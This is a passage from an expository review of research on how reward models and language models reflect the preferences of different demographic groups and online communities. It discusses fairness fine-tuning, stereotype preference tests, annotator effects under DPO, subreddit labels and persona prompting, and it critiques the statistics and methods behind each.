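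To check the largest gap between religious groups, researchers can shuffle the religion labels among participants, keeping each person's choices together, and recalculate the largest gap. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. Testing more reward models on the same people doesn't replace this check, because a few unusual choices by three Sikh participants can affect the results for every model.

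### Equal scores as a repair

Before proposing a repair called FaRM, Li and colleagues had a language model answer controversial questions as a member of each group, in at most 50 words. A reward model gave the "non-religious" answers an average score of −6.3, compared with −7.1 for the "Muslim" answers and −7.2 for the "Buddhist" ones. Because a language model wrote the answers rather than members of the groups, it's unclear whether the reward model gives lower scores to Buddhist views or just to answers that bring up Buddhism where it isn't relevant.

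FaRM takes pairs of these answers with very different scores and trains the reward model to score them equally. It minimises

(1 − λ) × average of (r(answer 1) − r(answer 2))² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²,

where λ controls how close the reward model stays to its original version. For a small Gemma model, the largest gap in agreement rates, averaged over the nine characteristics, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points. For a small Llama model, it fell from 5.5 to 3.1. Accuracy also fell in all four categories of RewardBench, by 3 to 6 points for Gemma and 5 to 11 for Llama.

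The gap between groups can shrink without any group being better off. A model that scores every text equally, or chooses at random, has no real gap and is useless to every group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the fairness part of the loss would favour a constant score if used alone. They say that agreement improved for groups the original model served badly and sometimes fell slightly for others. A developer would want to know these changes for each group, but they report only averages. They also tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which probably makes the repair look better than it is.

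Equal scores are also a strange target for groups that want different things, since they match neither Ana's preferences nor Ben's.

### Opinion rankings for 60 American groups

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle compared seven reward models' answers to 493 survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. The questions came from Pew Research Center surveys on subjects such as politics, science and personal relationships. For each model, Elle ranked the groups by how similar their answers were to the model's.

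The overall level of similarity depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked in a similar order across models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The models best matched people from the South with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less closely.

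Agreement between the models varied a lot by characteristic. The average correlation was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. Results are unstable for characteristics with few groups. With only two groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, the correlation between two models can only be 1 or −1, and an average of 0.05 results when five models favour one group and two favour the other.

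Similar rankings could mean that the models share a bias, or they could arise because a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to every option matches divided groups better than groups that mostly agree. For example, a model with equal shares for four options has a similarity of 1 to an evenly split group, but only 0.63 to a group whose shares are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. This might explain why people with extreme views ranked low. Comparing the real models' rankings with those of a hypothetical model that scores every option equally would show how much of the pattern this effect explains.

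Elle also tried to steer the reward models with three kinds of prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question about the group with its answer. None reliably moved a model closer to the group in the prompt, and most models did better with no steering. The effects were statistically significant but small. Steering made some models more likely to prefer stereotypes and another less likely.

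Elle collected most of the data between July and September 2024, from models that are now old. A newer reward model that can follow instructions might respond better to such prompts.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

Averages can also hide differences between characteristics. For example, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models had opposite stereotype biases for different characteristics. The table shows how often one leading model, Skywork-8B, preferred a sentence that contradicts a stereotype over one that fits it.

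| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Share preferring the contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall result is almost exactly what an unbiased model would get, although the model clearly favours gender stereotypes and tends to reject racial ones. With only 78 pairs, the religion result has a 95% interval that includes zero, so it does not show that the model avoids religious stereotypes.

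Testing each characteristic separately isn't always enough, because a model can treat "he" and "she" equally on average and still prefer sentences that link women or men with particular traits. On a test that changes only the gender of a pronoun, the reward model ArmoRM chose the female and male versions about equally often. But on the stereotype test, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail.

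### How annotators and design choices affect the tuned model

Differences between groups of annotators can carry over to a language model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a study in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They rated the answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An old model without safety training wrote the answers, so that people would see some offensive ones.

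Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives also rated them higher on this measure than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

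GPT-4o mini provided the scores, so these results don't show that some groups give better feedback. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might do worse by GPT-4o mini's standard of emotional awareness but better by the participants' own. Ali and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's scores with experts' and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't show whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

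The method of combining ratings had a larger effect than the annotators' demographics. The table shows how much training reduced toxicity compared with the original models, for each method of handling disagreement among annotators.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | −0.158 |
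| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | −0.039 |

People disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the last method discards most of the data, which could explain its poor result. Averaging and using one person's rating both produce one rating per answer, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference in their results. Averaging seems to help because it keeps some information about how strongly people objected. Similarly, a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 and a two-point scale by only 0.198.

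Raters within each group also often disagreed about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that someone is liberal or Black therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about how they will rate an answer.

### Whether a group label can replace attributes

If developers know which group a user belongs to, they might not need a list of attributes, because a model could learn each group's preferences directly from the group's choices. ComPO, which adds the name of a subreddit to the training data, is the best evidence for this approach.

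Kumar and colleagues collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. To reduce the advantage of early comments, they kept only pairs in which the later comment had more votes, usually at least twice as many. They trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name and measured how often each gave the more popular comment the higher score.

| Topic | Without the name | With the name |
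| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The gains of 0.1 to 1.2 points are small, but so was PrefPalette's average gain of 1.2 points from its 19 attributes on different Reddit data. The label may add little because the post often reveals the community. In Kumar and colleagues' language-model experiments, the subreddit's name helped less when a classifier could predict the subreddit from the post.

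The label seemed more useful for generating answers. Annotators judged which of two answers would get more votes in a given subreddit. They chose the answer from the model trained with subreddit names 46.5% of the time and the one from the model trained without them 37.1% of the time. The rest were ties. The advantage was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for the history subreddits were mixed. When the researchers gave the model the name of a random subreddit on the same broad topic, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those written with the right name only 41% to 48% of the time, so the model had learned something specific to each community.

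Although 58% of the annotators were at least occasional users of the subreddit they judged, most weren't regular members, because Kumar and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough of them. The annotators agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.36). The researchers also had only vote totals, so they had to treat each community as if its members shared the same preferences.

CommunityBench shows that a language model can identify a community without reliably predicting its preferences. Lin and Wei asked models to identify a community from a post, some comments and the distribution of votes among them. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it picked a community's favourite comment only 39% of the time. Without the votes, it kept 92% of its original accuracy at identifying communities, so it was apparently recognising the subject or the style of writing and making little use of the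 community's preferences.

Lin and Wei also tested whether models could predict how support was divided among the comments. The best model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the actual ranking. Communities were often divided, with an average entropy of 1.54. If the unit is bits, the maximum for four comments is 2, and a split of 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% would give roughly 1.54. The entropy partly reflects the test's design, since Lin and Wei chose comments for their different levels of popularity and had to estimate upvotes from net scores. But a label that records only the community's favourite comment would ignore this variation.

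Demographic labels can do worse than no label. Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 language models rate the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. They gave each model either no information about the reader or a profile with one or two characteristics, such as "woman" or "Black woman". They then compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. The effect of a profile was

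change = similarity to the group with the profile − similarity to the group without it.

Without a profile, nearly all the models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. Small groups tend to look further away, as explained above. When the researchers matched the number of ratings, the gaps shrank but the order mostly stayed the same.

Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models. For models trained to follow instructions, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles made these models' judgments slightly more similar to those of White people and men, but less similar to those of women, Asian people and especially Black people. The drop in similarity was largest for offensiveness, where a "Black" profile lowered similarity to Black annotators by 0.074 and a "Black woman" profile lowered it by 0.087.

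The table shows why this happened. It compares how much a group's average rating differed from the overall average with how much the profile changed instruction-trained models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

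The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, produced a nonexistent one for women and got the direction wrong for Asian annotators. On politeness, profiles still often brought the models' ratings closer to people's, mostly because the models had rated the emails as much less polite than people did and almost any profile raised their ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference.

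These ratings came from language models, not trained reward models, but developers often use language models to label preference data. Adding a demographic profile to represent a minority group could make the labels less like that group's judgments.

A likely reason these results differ from ComPO's is that ComPO's model learned what each label meant from the community's own votes, while the model in Occhipinti and colleagues' tests had to rely on associations it had learned earlier. Reddit users also choose their communities partly because they like what the members write, but they don't choose their age or ethnicity. And predicting a community's total votes is easier than predicting what one member will prefer.

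Even when learned from good data, a group label gives only the group's average weights. Suppose a group's members have an average weight of 0.5 on appeals to faith, with a standard deviation of 1. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 31% of the members have a negative weight and would rather avoid such appeals. A model that uses only the label would wrongly predict a positive weight for every one of them.

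A community label doesn't solve the problem of sparse attributes either. If a community has never voted on two comments that differ in appeals to faith, a model can't learn that preference from the community's label. Named attributes at least let researchers see which comparisons are missing and collect them. To compare the two approaches, researchers could train four models on the same votes, using the text alone, the text with labels, the text with attributes, and all three. They could then test the models on familiar communities and on new ones, whose labels would not appear in the training data.
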